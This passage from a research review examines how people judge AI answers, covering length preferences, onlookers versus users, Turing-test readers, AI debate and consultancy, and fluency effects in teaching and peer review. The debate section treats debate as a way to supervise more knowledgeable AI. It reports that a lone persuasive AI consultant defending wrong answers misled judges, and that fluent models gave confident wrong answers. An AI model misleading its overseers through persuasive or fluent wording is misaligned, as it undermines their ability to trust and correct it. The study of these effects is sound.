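| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

On the length scale, "too short" and "too long" counted as equally bad, but 90% of the low marks were for answers that were too long. Listeners found the answers as helpful and correct as readers did, but wanted them shorter.

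These ratings measured suitability, but listeners voted in a later part of the study. The researchers instructed two small models to be compact, use simple words and avoid lists, and trained them on other listeners' choices. Listeners preferred the new answers to the original model's, or called a tie, in 76.2% of comparisons on average. Because the changes went well beyond length and the figure includes ties, the result is only moderate evidence that listeners prefer shorter answers.

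People who use a voice assistant themselves don't always want the shortest reply. In *Keep it Short* (2022), by Haas, Rietzler and colleagues, 72 people each made eight requests to an assistant and found short replies about as useful and likable as full sentences, and more efficient, especially for commands. But in *Understanding User Preferences of Voice Assistant Answer Structures for Personal Health Data* (2024), 82 people asked about health data and strongly preferred full sentences to keywords or minimal replies, even though full sentences took the longest.

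Users may prefer the shorter answer when they can check the result themselves. Someone who tells an assistant to turn on a lamp can see whether it worked, but a bare number in reply to a health question leaves some doubt about what the number refers to. Even the full sentences in these studies were far shorter than a typical chatbot answer, so a preference for them is little evidence that users prefer long text.

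None of this carries over safely to jokes, companion apps or short public statements, where brevity may be a large part of the appeal.

### Why the direction varies

| Dataset | Who voted | Text | Advantage of longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | People who wrote the prompt | Median of 57 words | Clear |
| PARIKSHA | Onlookers | Up to 300 words | Slight, and smaller for gaps over 100 words |
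| HH-RLHF | People who held the chat | Chat replies | Very small |
| Alpaca answers | Onlookers | About 50 words | None |
| News summaries | Onlookers | Short summaries | Weak or none |

The results only partly fit the idea that length matters more when answers are short. Extra length mattered most among short answers in the French votes on Compar:IA, and the figure for PRISM's short answers is also high. But the Alpaca answers were about as short as PRISM's, and length made no difference there.

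A better explanation may be that voters prefer longer answers when the extra words add content. All the Alpaca answers came from one model, as did both answers in each pair in PRISM's later turns, where the effect of length was a third as large as in the first turns. Bharadwaj and colleagues' padded answers added almost nothing new, and they lost to the shorter ones. Length had a larger advantage in PRISM's first turns and in PARIKSHA, which compared different models, whose longer answers are more likely to include facts or examples that the shorter ones lack. The news summaries are an exception, because they came from different systems and length still mattered little, but a summary can only be so long because its purpose is to leave things out.

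The right length for an answer also depends on the task. NVIDIA told its annotators, in guidelines printed in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), to judge verbosity against what the prompt calls for. If someone asks a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and gives reasons is verbose. Answers of the same length can therefore receive opposite marks on different prompts. In a dataset that mixes simple questions with requests for detailed advice, the overall preference for longer or shorter answers will depend on the proportion of each.

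Listeners have to sit through a needless paragraph that readers could skip in a second, which helps to explain the results for speech. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared ratings of the same answers as text and as audio for 100 prompts. For the three prompts with the largest disagreement, readers and listeners preferred opposite answers. According to the study, readers can skip stray formatting marks, but the marks become serious disruptions when a voice reads them out. If voters on a website can skim extra text with almost no effort, they have little reason to penalise it.

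Whether the voter needs the answer might also matter, but the table shows no simple pattern. Among voters who interacted with the model, those in PRISM clearly favoured longer answers and those in HH-RLHF barely did. Among onlookers, the Alpaca raters did not lean towards longer answers, but PARIKSHA's workers did, even though Karya paid them a fixed 10 rupees per item, which gave them a reason to prefer short ones. The datasets differ in too many other ways to rule out an effect of needing the answer.

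### Asking for brevity and rewarding it

PRISM's participants also said what they wanted in comments after their conversations. Using keyword rules, Chen and colleagues found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter or more concise answers, and 24% asked for longer or more detailed ones. More people also praised detail (32%) than brevity (12%). The rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder would have found, so the true shares must be higher, but the comments don't suggest that participants as a group wanted brevity but failed to vote for it.

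People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores. The researchers estimate that length would have an effect 6.16 points lower on the scores of someone who asked for brevity in half their conversations than on those of someone who never asked for a change in length. That would cancel the average preference of 5.56 points for longer answers and leave that person roughly indifferent, though this is an extrapolation because few people asked that often. The link was weaker (3.50 points) but still clear when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so it doesn't depend on people explaining scores they had already given.

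Participants' stated rankings of general qualities such as factuality and fluency did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length, but the survey never asked about length itself. A developer who wants to know whether a user likes short answers should probably ask directly.

Participants also differed in how much they rewarded length. If their preferences follow a bell curve with the spread that Chen and colleagues estimated, about 9% of people would give higher scores to shorter answers. The study had only about six conversations per person, too few to identify these people reliably.

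People who ask for a shorter answer may want something other than fewer words. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 35 people with teaching experience compared an AI tutor's conversations with a human tutor's. They judged the AI more concise overall, although its conversations had more messages in 135 cases and fewer in only 68. When the AI's conversation was shorter, raters chose it as more concise 74% of the time, but they chose the human's only 40% of the time when that was shorter. However, the raters saw only the first five turns of each conversation, so the AI may have been more concise in the part they read.

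## Onlookers compared with people who used the system

In most voting records and rating datasets, different people judge different texts, so they can't show what an onlooker loses by not having used the system. A few studies ask outsiders to judge conversations that the users have already judged. The outsiders' ratings of single conversations match the users' ratings poorly, but some of the mismatch is random, and the users are sometimes wrong.

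### Noise and bias

An onlooker's vote can differ from a user's because of noise or bias. Noise is random variation, such as a careless click or a remark that seems warm to one reader and glib to another. Bias shifts many onlookers' votes in the same direction.

Suppose a proportion q of onlookers vote at random and the rest vote as users do. The share of onlookers who choose answer A is then

$$P_{\text{onlookers}} = \frac{q}{2} + (1-q)\,P_{\text{users}}$$

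If 70% of users prefer A, and half the onlookers vote at random while the rest vote as users do, A gets 60% of the onlookers' votes. Its lead drops from 147 leaderboard points to 70. A will still come out ahead with enough votes, because random voting can't reverse a lead. But if B's layout appeals to onlookers so much that only 40% choose A, B wins, and collecting more votes makes the wrong result look more certain.

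Noise is the more likely explanation when onlookers disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with the user. Bias is more likely when they agree with each other but not with the user, or when they do worse than chance on a question with a right answer.

Votes from onlookers and users are measured against some standard, and the user's opinion is not always the right standard. It is hard to dispute a user's claim to have enjoyed a conversation, but users can easily be wrong about whether an answer was true.

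### Ratings of the same conversations

Svikhnushina and Pu's *Online vs Offline* (2024) started with 1,920 conversations from their earlier project. Crowd workers had acted out 480 emotional situations, half happy and half unhappy, with each of four chatbots. After six turns, the workers rated the chatbot on qualities such as empathy and politeness, and gave the conversation one of three overall grades.

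In October 2023, the researchers asked 441 outsiders to read the conversations and answer the same questions. They kept the original hiring rules, collected three outside ratings for each original one, and rejected a quarter of the work for suspicious timing or contradictory answers.

The outsiders barely agreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for overall quality. Their overall ratings of single conversations had a correlation of only 0.32 with the users' ratings.

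Raters who disagree this much can't match anyone else's ratings closely. If alpha is roughly the reliability of one rater, the highest correlation that the average of k raters can reach is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}}$$

For three raters and an alpha of 0.11, this limit is about 0.52. Noise in the users' ratings lowers it further. This makes the correlation of 0.32 weaker evidence that outsiders and users wanted different things from a chatbot. Much of the disagreement between the two groups probably comes from outsiders who were unsure or not paying much attention.

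The outsiders also missed information that was in the text. Svikhnushina and Pu gave the same conversations to GPT-4 with detailed instructions, and its ratings correlated with the users' at 0.58. GPT-4 hadn't taken part in the conversations either, so a reader could in principle have matched the users' opinions much more closely than these readers did.

But noise doesn't seem to explain everything. The users' ratings differed between happy and unhappy situations, while the outsiders' ratings showed no detectable difference. The researchers measured such effects with the F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the random spread within them.

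| Effect on the ratings | F for users | F for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot it was | 257.9 | 85.1 |
| Happy or unhappy situation | 43.2 | 0.9 |
| The two in combination | 9.8 | 1.4 |

The effect of the chatbot shrank to a third. If outsiders had only added noise, the effect of the situation should have shrunk by about the same proportion, to an F of about 15, but the researchers found an F of 0.9. This rough calculation suggests that outsiders were less sensitive to something that mattered to users in these conversations. It doesn't show that outsiders favoured any particular chatbot.

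The users were acting out scripted situations, so their feelings may have been weaker than those of someone with a real problem. The chatbots date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the size of the gap could be different for current systems.

### Why the averages agree so much better

When Svikhnushina and Pu compared average scores for each chatbot instead of scores for single conversations, the Pearson correlation between outsiders' and users' scores rose from 0.32 to 0.97. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the chatbots' order, was 0.61 and could have been chance (p = 0.11).

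The rise to 0.97 comes mostly from averaging, which reduces noise. The reported p-value is consistent with a comparison of eight averages, two for each chatbot (one for happy situations and one for unhappy ones). If so, each average covers 240 conversations, and averaging that many independent ratings divides the random error by about 15, the square root of 240.

The two system-level figures differ because a Pearson correlation can be high when raters merely separate very good systems from very bad ones. In an invented example, users give eight systems these average scores, and onlookers reverse the order within the bottom four and within the top four:

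| System | Users' average | Onlookers' average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| B | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| C | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| D | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| E | 2.50 | 2.65 |
| F | 2.55 | 2.60 |
| G | 2.60 | 2.55 |
| H | 2.65 | 2.50 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99 because the gap between the groups is much larger than the differences within them. The Spearman correlation is only 0.52 because every system has the wrong rank. Something similar probably happened with the real chatbots, although eight averages are too few to tell how well the outsiders ranked chatbots with similar scores.

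For a leaderboard, the lower figure is more worrying. It doesn't take thousands of votes to tell a very good system from a very bad one. Systems with nearly equal scores are harder to rank, and a correlation of 0.97 provides little information about them.

Neither correlation would show a bias that affected every chatbot equally. If the outsiders had marked every conversation half a point too low, both figures would stay the same. This bias wouldn't change a ranking, but it would matter to anyone who used the scores to decide whether a chatbot was good enough.

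### Whether the chatbot sounds like the user

Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, made a similar comparison with newer systems, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Thirty-nine crowd workers held 314 conversations of about 20 messages each. The workers described an emotional experience in half of the conversations and asked about a topic such as the piano in the other half. In some conversations the researchers told the system to match the user's style, in others they told it to use a different style, and in the rest they gave no instruction about style.

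Afterwards, the users rated how much they liked the conversation, how consistent the system was and how similar its style was to their own. Three outsiders each rated 96 of the conversations, with instructions to answer as if they were the user.

| Quality | Correlation between users and outsiders, emotional conversations | Correlation between users and outsiders, topic conversations |
|---|---|---|
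| Liking | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Consistency | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Similarity of style | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| Empathy | 0.27 | |
| Engagingness | | 0.14 |

Only the 0.35 was statistically significant. Each column covers about 50 conversations, so the true values could be a fair amount higher or lower. Still, asking outsiders to imagine themselves as the user didn't make their ratings interchangeable with the user's.

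Users who thought the system sounded like them tended to like the conversation a lot more (correlations of 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for topic ones). Onlookers' ratings of similarity had almost no relation to how much the user liked the conversation (−0.19 and 0.19).

Numaya and colleagues conclude that users and outsiders perceive different aspects of style. Users who enjoyed a conversation may instead have given it high marks for everything. Their liking also correlated strongly with their ratings of empathy (0.74) and engagingness (0.80), which fits this explanation.

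In one conversation, a user said they had been ready to do their taxes at the weekend. The system guessed that something unexpected had come up, then that the user was cutting it close. Both guesses were wrong. The user gave the system 2 out of 5 for similarity of style, while outsiders gave it an average of 4.33. The researchers suggest that the user noticed having to adapt to the system's casual tone, but the user might just have been annoyed at having to correct it twice.

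Numaya and colleagues provide more evidence of noise than of bias. Agreement among the outsiders was low on every quality, with alpha below 0.25. It is also hard to tell from the study whether outsiders were more generous or harsher than users overall, because the researchers picked the 96 conversations to cover the whole range of users' style ratings, which made the sample untypical of the 314.

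In the topic conversations, onlookers' ratings of consistency predicted users' liking (0.47) somewhat better than onlookers' own liking did (0.35). Onlookers may therefore be more useful when they judge something they can check in the text than when they guess what the user felt. But with only 46 conversations, the difference could easily be chance, and in the emotional conversations the two figures were nearly equal.

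### Reading someone else's Turing test

A question with a right answer makes it easier to separate noise from bias. In a Turing test, an interrogator exchanges messages with an unseen witness and decides whether the witness is a human or a machine. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) took 500 transcripts from more than 6,000 Turing tests that two of them had run earlier. Half the witnesses were human. The team recruited 109 undergraduates, who each read 50 of the transcripts and decided whether each witness was a human or a machine.

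The live interrogators were right 64.8% of the time, while the readers were right 48.6%, about what chance would give.

The results for individual witnesses show a bias, although the overall figure looks like random guessing. The sample included a version of GPT-4 that had been the most successful AI witness in the live tests. The researchers had chosen the transcripts so that about half of the live interrogators (50.9%) had called it human. Readers guessing at random would also have called it human about 50% of the time, but they did so in 78% of their verdicts. They called the real humans human only 58.2% of the time.

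In other words, readers thought this AI system was more human than people were. Adding more readers would have made that error more certain.

The onlookers correctly identified ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 85% of the time, so they weren't clicking without reading. They were about as accurate as the live interrogators at identifying humans and ELIZA, and less accurate only on the GPT models.

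Readers who called a witness human most often cited its plausible replies and informal tone. Both are cues in the sense of the lens model, and a language model can produce both on request. Many readers said they had changed their approach during the experiment and begun to treat inappropriate slang or too much informality as a sign of AI. Their accuracy rose slightly as they went on, even though nobody told them which verdicts were right.

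The two groups differed in other ways besides whether they could ask questions. The researchers recruited the live interrogators through social media, while the readers were psychology students who earned course credit. Reading 50 transcripts in a row is also duller than questioning a machine yourself. The interrogators could see how long each reply took, which may have helped some of them, but the readers couldn't. Rathi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole difference in accuracy to reading rather than taking part.

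Readers did worse on longer transcripts, even though these contain more evidence. The researchers reasonably suggest that interrogators, who could stop early, may have done so when the witness gave itself away. A short transcript might therefore contain an especially revealing reply.

As in the ratings of emotional conversations, the transcripts contained clues that readers missed. A statistical test based on the predictability of the witness's wording distinguished humans from machines with 69% accuracy, better than either group of people. The researchers had tuned the test on the same transcripts, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones. GPT-4 was no substitute for a human reader, as it was right only 36.4% of the time when given the transcripts one at a time, and it called the best GPT-4 witness human in 70.9% of cases.

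The experiment shows that onlookers can share an error that people in the conversation mostly don't make. However, its participants judged whether a witness was human rather than which answer was better, and its AI witnesses date from 2023. The result still matters for votes on AI answers because the readers saw exactly the same words as the interrogators, including the replies to their questions, but could not ask about whatever seemed suspicious to them.

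### Cases where users were the ones misled

When a user and an onlooker disagree, the user may be the one who is wrong. In 2022, Lee and colleagues asked 350 crowd workers to spend half an hour on a crossword with help from one of four language models of the GPT-3 generation. Users rated TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, the most helpful model on all five puzzles. But its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one puzzle, and on another they did significantly worse.

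The averages for two weaker models show a similar mismatch.

| Model | Fluency (1 to 5) | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Correct letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.65 | 3.14 | 63% |
| TextBabbage | 3.14 | 2.27 | 47% |
| Davinci | 2.26 | 1.92 | 55% |

Users found TextBabbage more fluent and more helpful than Davinci, but those who worked with Davinci got more letters right. The difference in letters could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models trained to follow instructions gave wrong answers in confident, fluent language, and that users mistook these answers for help.

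These users could ask as many questions as they liked and check each suggestion against the crossing words. If a fluent model still seemed more useful to them than it was, then fluency can sway people even when they use a system themselves. The study didn't ask outsiders to rate how helpful the models were, so it doesn't show whether onlookers would have done better.

In the same project, users and outsiders favoured different models for summarising news articles. Thirty-nine users edited the models' summaries, and 18 outsiders rated a sample of the unedited ones.

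| | TextDavinci | TextBabbage |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, according to users (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 3.40 |
| Size of users' edits, in words | 12.4 | 16.3 |
| Consistent with the article, according to outsiders | 65% | 89% |
| Relevance, according to outsiders (1 to 5) | 4.07 | 4.15 |
| Coherence, according to outsiders (1 to 5) | 4.70 | 4.51 |

TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles. A sentence copied from an article is almost certain to be consistent with it, but it may make a poor summary. Users found TextDavinci's summaries a better starting point and changed fewer words in them.

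The outsiders answered a question about consistency, while the users answered one about how much the model had helped. An organiser who wanted to know which model saved people work would therefore have picked the wrong one from the outsiders' scores. This is a problem of validity, and it isn't evidence of noise or bias in the outsiders' answers to their own question.

A third task, writing metaphors, produced a weaker version of the same result. Users gave TextDavinci the highest marks for helpfulness, while outsiders preferred the sentences people had written with Davinci (88% positive ratings, compared with 78% for TextDavinci). Only 32 users and seven outsiders took part, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The outsiders' ratings also partly reflected the skill of the people who wrote the sentences with the AI's help.

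Users may also be worse judges than onlookers when an answer flatters them, but Bharadwaj and colleagues studied only onlookers' reactions to flattery, and Sharma and colleagues studied only users' votes. A proper test would show the same flattering answer to the person it praises and to someone else. Arena could have run such a test on its video leaderboards while both users and onlookers were voting there, although videos are not very well suited to flattery.

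### When the other side asks the questions

The best evidence that onlookers can do as well as people who ask questions comes from research on AI debate. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories, each with two possible answers. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated each question over three rounds, each defending one answer. The debaters could read the story, but the human judges could not. The debaters could also quote the story, and software marked each quotation that appeared in it. Each debate was at most 900 words long.

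Judges who read a finished debate were as accurate as judges who could comment or ask a question after each round. Overall, debate judges were 88% accurate, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

Khan and colleagues call this surprising, since asking questions should let judges direct a debate towards whatever they are unsure about. A plausible explanation is that readers already see the main objections without having to think of them, because each debater gains by pointing out the other's weak arguments and misleading quotations.

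A modest difference in accuracy is possible despite the "identical" result. The test phase produced 953 judgements, or about 190 per set-up if they were spread evenly over the five set-ups. With that many, a true gap of five or six points could have gone unnoticed. Asking questions probably did not give a large advantage, at least with these judges.

The judges were also much more carefully selected and trained than a typical crowd. The researchers recruited 30 people, trained them and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions well. Those 21 then had weeks of practice before the final test. Such judges may read a transcript much more carefully than someone who votes on a website, whether or not the judges can ask questions.

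Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Judges were right 78% of the time with consultancy, compared with 88% with debate and 60% for people with no help.

In consultancy, too, some people questioned the consultant themselves, while others read an exchange in which GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions. Debate beat consultancy in both versions, but the evidence was stronger for readers (p = 0.001) than for questioners (p = 0.048). Since debate was equally accurate either way, people may have done a little better against a lone consultant when they could ask their own questions. This inference is weak because a p-value depends on the number of judgements as well as the size of the gap.

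Being able to ask questions helps only people who ask the right ones. The most common mistake in consultancy was failing to get the consultant to produce the key quotations when it was defending the wrong answer. In Compar:IA's records, bold type influenced votes less after several exchanges, but this is only weak evidence that follow-up questions help.

An ordinary pairwise vote falls between debate and consultancy. The voter sees two answers, which helps when they contradict each other, but neither system has read or criticized the other's answer. In the Excel example, a debater would probably have pointed out that COUNT ignores text and so would return zero, but an ordinary voter sees two formulas and has to know this already.

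The finding that readers did as well as questioners therefore applies most clearly to votes where each system criticises the other and readers can trust the quotations. It is much weaker evidence about onlookers who see two polished answers with no criticism of either.

### Debates about facts that readers can't look up

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) tested debate without a hidden story or a tool for checking quotations. The study involved 507 people and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft.

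Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again. They were onlookers because none of the study's five set-ups let people intervene in a debate.

| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Judged a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it in a group | 52.0% | 63.0% |

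The improvement in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the small fall with a consultant was not. The improvement in the third row was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

The first row probably overstates how much people learned. They started below 50%, so a debate that merely confused everyone into guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50% by weakening a shared false belief. Only the part above 50% is clear evidence that people moved towards the truth. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92, which is small enough that this part could be due to chance. The 63.0% in the third row makes a real benefit more likely, because that group started near 50% and was larger.

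The comparison with consultancy has a similar weakness. Afterwards, debate readers were about nine points more accurate than people who had judged a consultant, but the groups had only roughly 92 and 80 people, so the gap could be due to chance.

The two debate studies suggest that a single persuasive AI system is harder to judge than two that disagree. Khan and colleagues also found that, with AI models as judges, making a consultant more persuasive lowered the judges' accuracy, while making both debaters more persuasive raised it.

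Accuracy in the 2026 study was far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported. Judges in the earlier study were trained and could rely on verified quotations, whereas participants in the 2026 study had to decide which debater to believe. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' experiment with sources, links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations did not. Being unable to check may hinder onlookers more than being unable to ask questions.

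Carro and colleagues also tested whether onlookers know when they are right. Among people who read debates, 61.3% of judgements were correct, compared with 74.0% among those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Confidence was therefore a useful but imperfect signal of accuracy.

Combining judgements helped as well. When the researchers grouped participants and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident participants, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

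## Rating studies in teaching, peer review and online reviews

Most records of votes on AI answers contain no independent measure of which answer was better. By contrast, universities can compare students' ratings of a lecturer with their scores on a later exam, and researchers can lengthen a peer review without adding anything useful and see whether its ratings change. Such studies show how far ratings can depart from what they are meant to measure. In several of them, the raters also knew more than someone reading an AI transcript, or had more chance to ask questions.

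### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly tested whether an impressive enough lecture could leave experienced students feeling that they had learned something from meaningless material (Knight, 1977, *The Dr. Fox Effect*). The researchers hired a distinguished-looking actor, invented a biography for him and had him speak on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Armstrong (1980) describes an hour of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant humour, with 30 minutes for discussion. The 55 listeners included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. In a questionnaire afterwards, they described the lecture as clear and stimulating, and none of them realised it was nonsense.

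The first 11 listeners saw the actor in person, and the other 44 watched a recording. Those 11 could question him, but this did not expose him. Asking questions does little to help people who don't know enough game theory to judge the answers.

The experiment has two serious weaknesses. No comparison group heard a real lecture on the same subject, so it gives no estimate of how much the actor's manner raised the ratings. The questionnaire also dealt mostly with delivery, such as whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, and listeners could truthfully say that he did.

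Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original recording to new groups of students. The students also liked the lecture, but when asked directly, they said they had learned nothing from it. So the original audience may have enjoyed the talk without being fooled about its content, and a vague question about quality may have hidden this. A more precise question helped here, although it had not helped Wu and Aji's crowd.

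Ware and a colleague later ran a controlled version that varied both the amount of content in a lecture and how engaging the delivery was. Students learned more from the engaging lectures, so they had good reason to rate them highly. But when the delivery was engaging, their ratings no longer reflected how much content the lecture had. If votes on AI text work the same way, votes between two polished answers would reflect their content less than votes between two plain ones.

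Dr. Fox's audience also had false credentials to go on, whereas Arena's voters judge unnamed systems.

### Fluent lecturers

Later experiments changed only the delivery of a lecture. In 2013, Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short videos in which an instructor explained a scientific concept. In the fluent version, she stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke without notes. In the other, she slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more and rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective. The two groups did not differ significantly on a test of what they had learned.

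Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, used a 22-minute lecture, which is closer to a real class. Students again rated the fluent instructor higher and were sometimes more confident, but they did not necessarily learn more. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

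The students in these experiments resemble observing voters because they watched a fixed recording and could not ask questions. But they judged an instructor's voice and posture, which AI text lacks. The nearest equivalent is probably confident wording, which led the crowd in Hosking and colleagues' experiment to miss factual errors.

### Feeling of learning and test scores

People who take part in a class can also misjudge it. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, ran an experiment in week 12 of two introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split the students in each course between two rooms. In one room, an instructor gave a polished lecture and solved example problems while the students filled in the answers. In the other, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave the same solutions.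 At the next class, on a new topic, the rooms swapped methods, so each of the 149 students had both.

After each class, the students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The author of the tests had not seen the teaching materials. Students rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower in the group-work class but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test.

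If the two methods were systems on a leaderboard, votes based on the students' feelings would give the lecture about 65% of the contests and a lead of about 110 points, using the same rough conversion as for the psychology experiments. If test scores decided the contests instead, the group work would win about 63% and lead by about 90 points.

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to fluency. Of 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the group-work classes disjointed compared with the lecture. Working on hard problems also made students aware of what they didn't understand, and they took the effort as a sign that they were learning badly.

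The statistical support for this explanation is weaker. Students who agreed that "The instructor was effective at teaching" felt they had learned more, and once the analysis included this rating, the teaching method made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. The researchers treated the rating as a measure of fluency because students in further interviews said they took it to mean clarity, organisation and smooth flow. But the rating is so close to a general rating of the class that students who enjoyed themselves may have given high marks on both questions.

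Students who understood physics better judged their own learning somewhat more accurately. The evidence for this was only moderately strong, but the result fits the psychology experiments in which experts were harder to impress.

Other studies have mixed results on whether students usually undervalue active teaching. In a survey in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But in the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more in the active classes. The researchers suggest that these older students may have been better at judging their own learning. The Harvard result comes from only two instructors and eight class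 sessions, so it would be unwise to treat 0.56 as a general figure.

Still, these students had far more contact with what they were rating than most voters on AI answers do. The instructor in the group-work class walked around the room asking questions and helping, yet the students rated that class lower. A chatbot that makes students attempt a problem before it gives the solution could lose votes for the same reason. Like most people who vote on AI answers, the students gave their ratings before they found out how well they had done.

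### Student ratings and exam results

A larger group of studies has tested whether students learn more from the instructors they rate highly. Researchers usually choose a course with many sections, each taught by a different instructor but with the same final exam. They then correlate each section's average instructor rating with its average exam score.

In 1981, Cohen pooled 68 such studies and reported an average correlation of .43, which supporters of student ratings cited for decades. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that this figure came largely from small studies, many covering only five to ten sections. With five sections, a correlation has to be above about .88 to be statistically significant, while with 100 sections .20 is enough. Publication bias therefore favours small studies that overestimated the correlation.

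The individual results fit this account. Two 1953 studies of psychology courses, each covering five sections, found correlations of .89 and −.80. The largest study, with 190 sections of microeconomics, found .04. Uttl and colleagues reanalysed three earlier reviews in several ways.

| Earlier review and what students rated | Original average | Studies with 30 or more sections | Adjusted for small-study effects |
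|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen (1981), instructor overall | .43 | .27 | .27 |
| Feldman (1989), preparation and organisation | .57 | .11 | .05 |
| Clayson (2009), instructor overall | .33 | −.02 | .06 |

The correlation in Cohen's data shrank but did not disappear. Uttl and colleagues found an average correlation of .23 in their own collection of studies before any correction for small studies, and they concluded that ratings and learning have no significant relationship.

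Students may be able to recognise good teaching even if their ratings correlate only weakly with exam scores. Most of the studies did not assign students to sections at random, and exam scores depend heavily on ability and earlier knowledge. If the instructors on a course differ only a little in how much they raise exam scores, even perfect judges would produce a weak correlation. Students may also value things an exam doesn't measure, such as whether an instructor makes them want to take another course.

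Student ratings of teaching should be more reliable than votes on AI text. Students know who is teaching them, spend months with that person and can ask questions throughout. Universities use the ratings to decide on hiring and promotion, so they matter a good deal to the instructor, though usually less to the student. If even these ratings correlate poorly with exam results, the opinion of someone who has exchanged two messages with a chatbot is a doubtful standard for judging onlookers' votes.

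### Strangers watching silent clips

Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) found that strangers' impressions of teachers from short, silent video clips predicted students' ratings. They filmed 13 graduate students teaching undergraduate classes and cut three ten-second clips from each recording. Nine people who had never met the teachers watched the clips and rated qualities such as confidence, enthusiasm and warmth. Their combined ratings correlated at .76 with the ratings that the teachers' own students gave at the end of term.

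With only 13 teachers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .4 to .9. Even .4 would be impressive for half a minute of film. The film was silent, so the strangers could not have judged the teachers' explanations.

It would be easy to conclude that onlookers are good judges of teaching, but the experiment compared them only with the students. If correlations between ratings by strangers (A), ratings by students (B) and exam results (C) are all measured on the same teachers, the correlation between A and C must lie in the range

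$$r_{AB}\,r_{BC} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}$$

If the students' ratings had a correlation of .10 with exam results, which is within the range of Uttl and colleagues' estimates, the strangers' ratings could have any correlation with exam results from −.57 to .72. The strangers' agreement with the students is therefore almost no evidence of whether the strangers could identify the teachers from whom students learned most.

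Both groups may have responded to the teacher's manner, which would be reasonable if confident and enthusiastic teachers teach better, and a shared bias if they don't. The same doubt applies to Svikhnushina and Pu's study, in which outsiders' average ratings of chatbots correlated almost perfectly with users' ratings. Outsiders who match users this closely can replace them in a survey of what users like, but the two groups could agree because they both like fluent text rather than because they both know the facts.

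### Lengthened peer reviews

Peer review is the closest parallel to an observing voter who reads an AI answer. Before a conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it, and organisers sometimes ask people to rate those reviews. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) studied such ratings at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference.

In a randomised trial, researchers lengthened one review of each of ten papers without trying to improve it. They repeated headings as introductory sentences, copied the summary into other sections, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and pasted in the paper's own abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. Each of 458 experienced reviewers then rated either an original or a lengthened review on a scale from 1 to 7. The lengthened reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73.

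Goldberg and colleagues also compared every rating of a long version with every rating of the corresponding original. The long version scored higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half. If this were a share of pairwise votes, it would equal a lead of 100 leaderboard points, with a plausible range of about 70 to 140.

| Quality | Long version scored higher |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | 64% |
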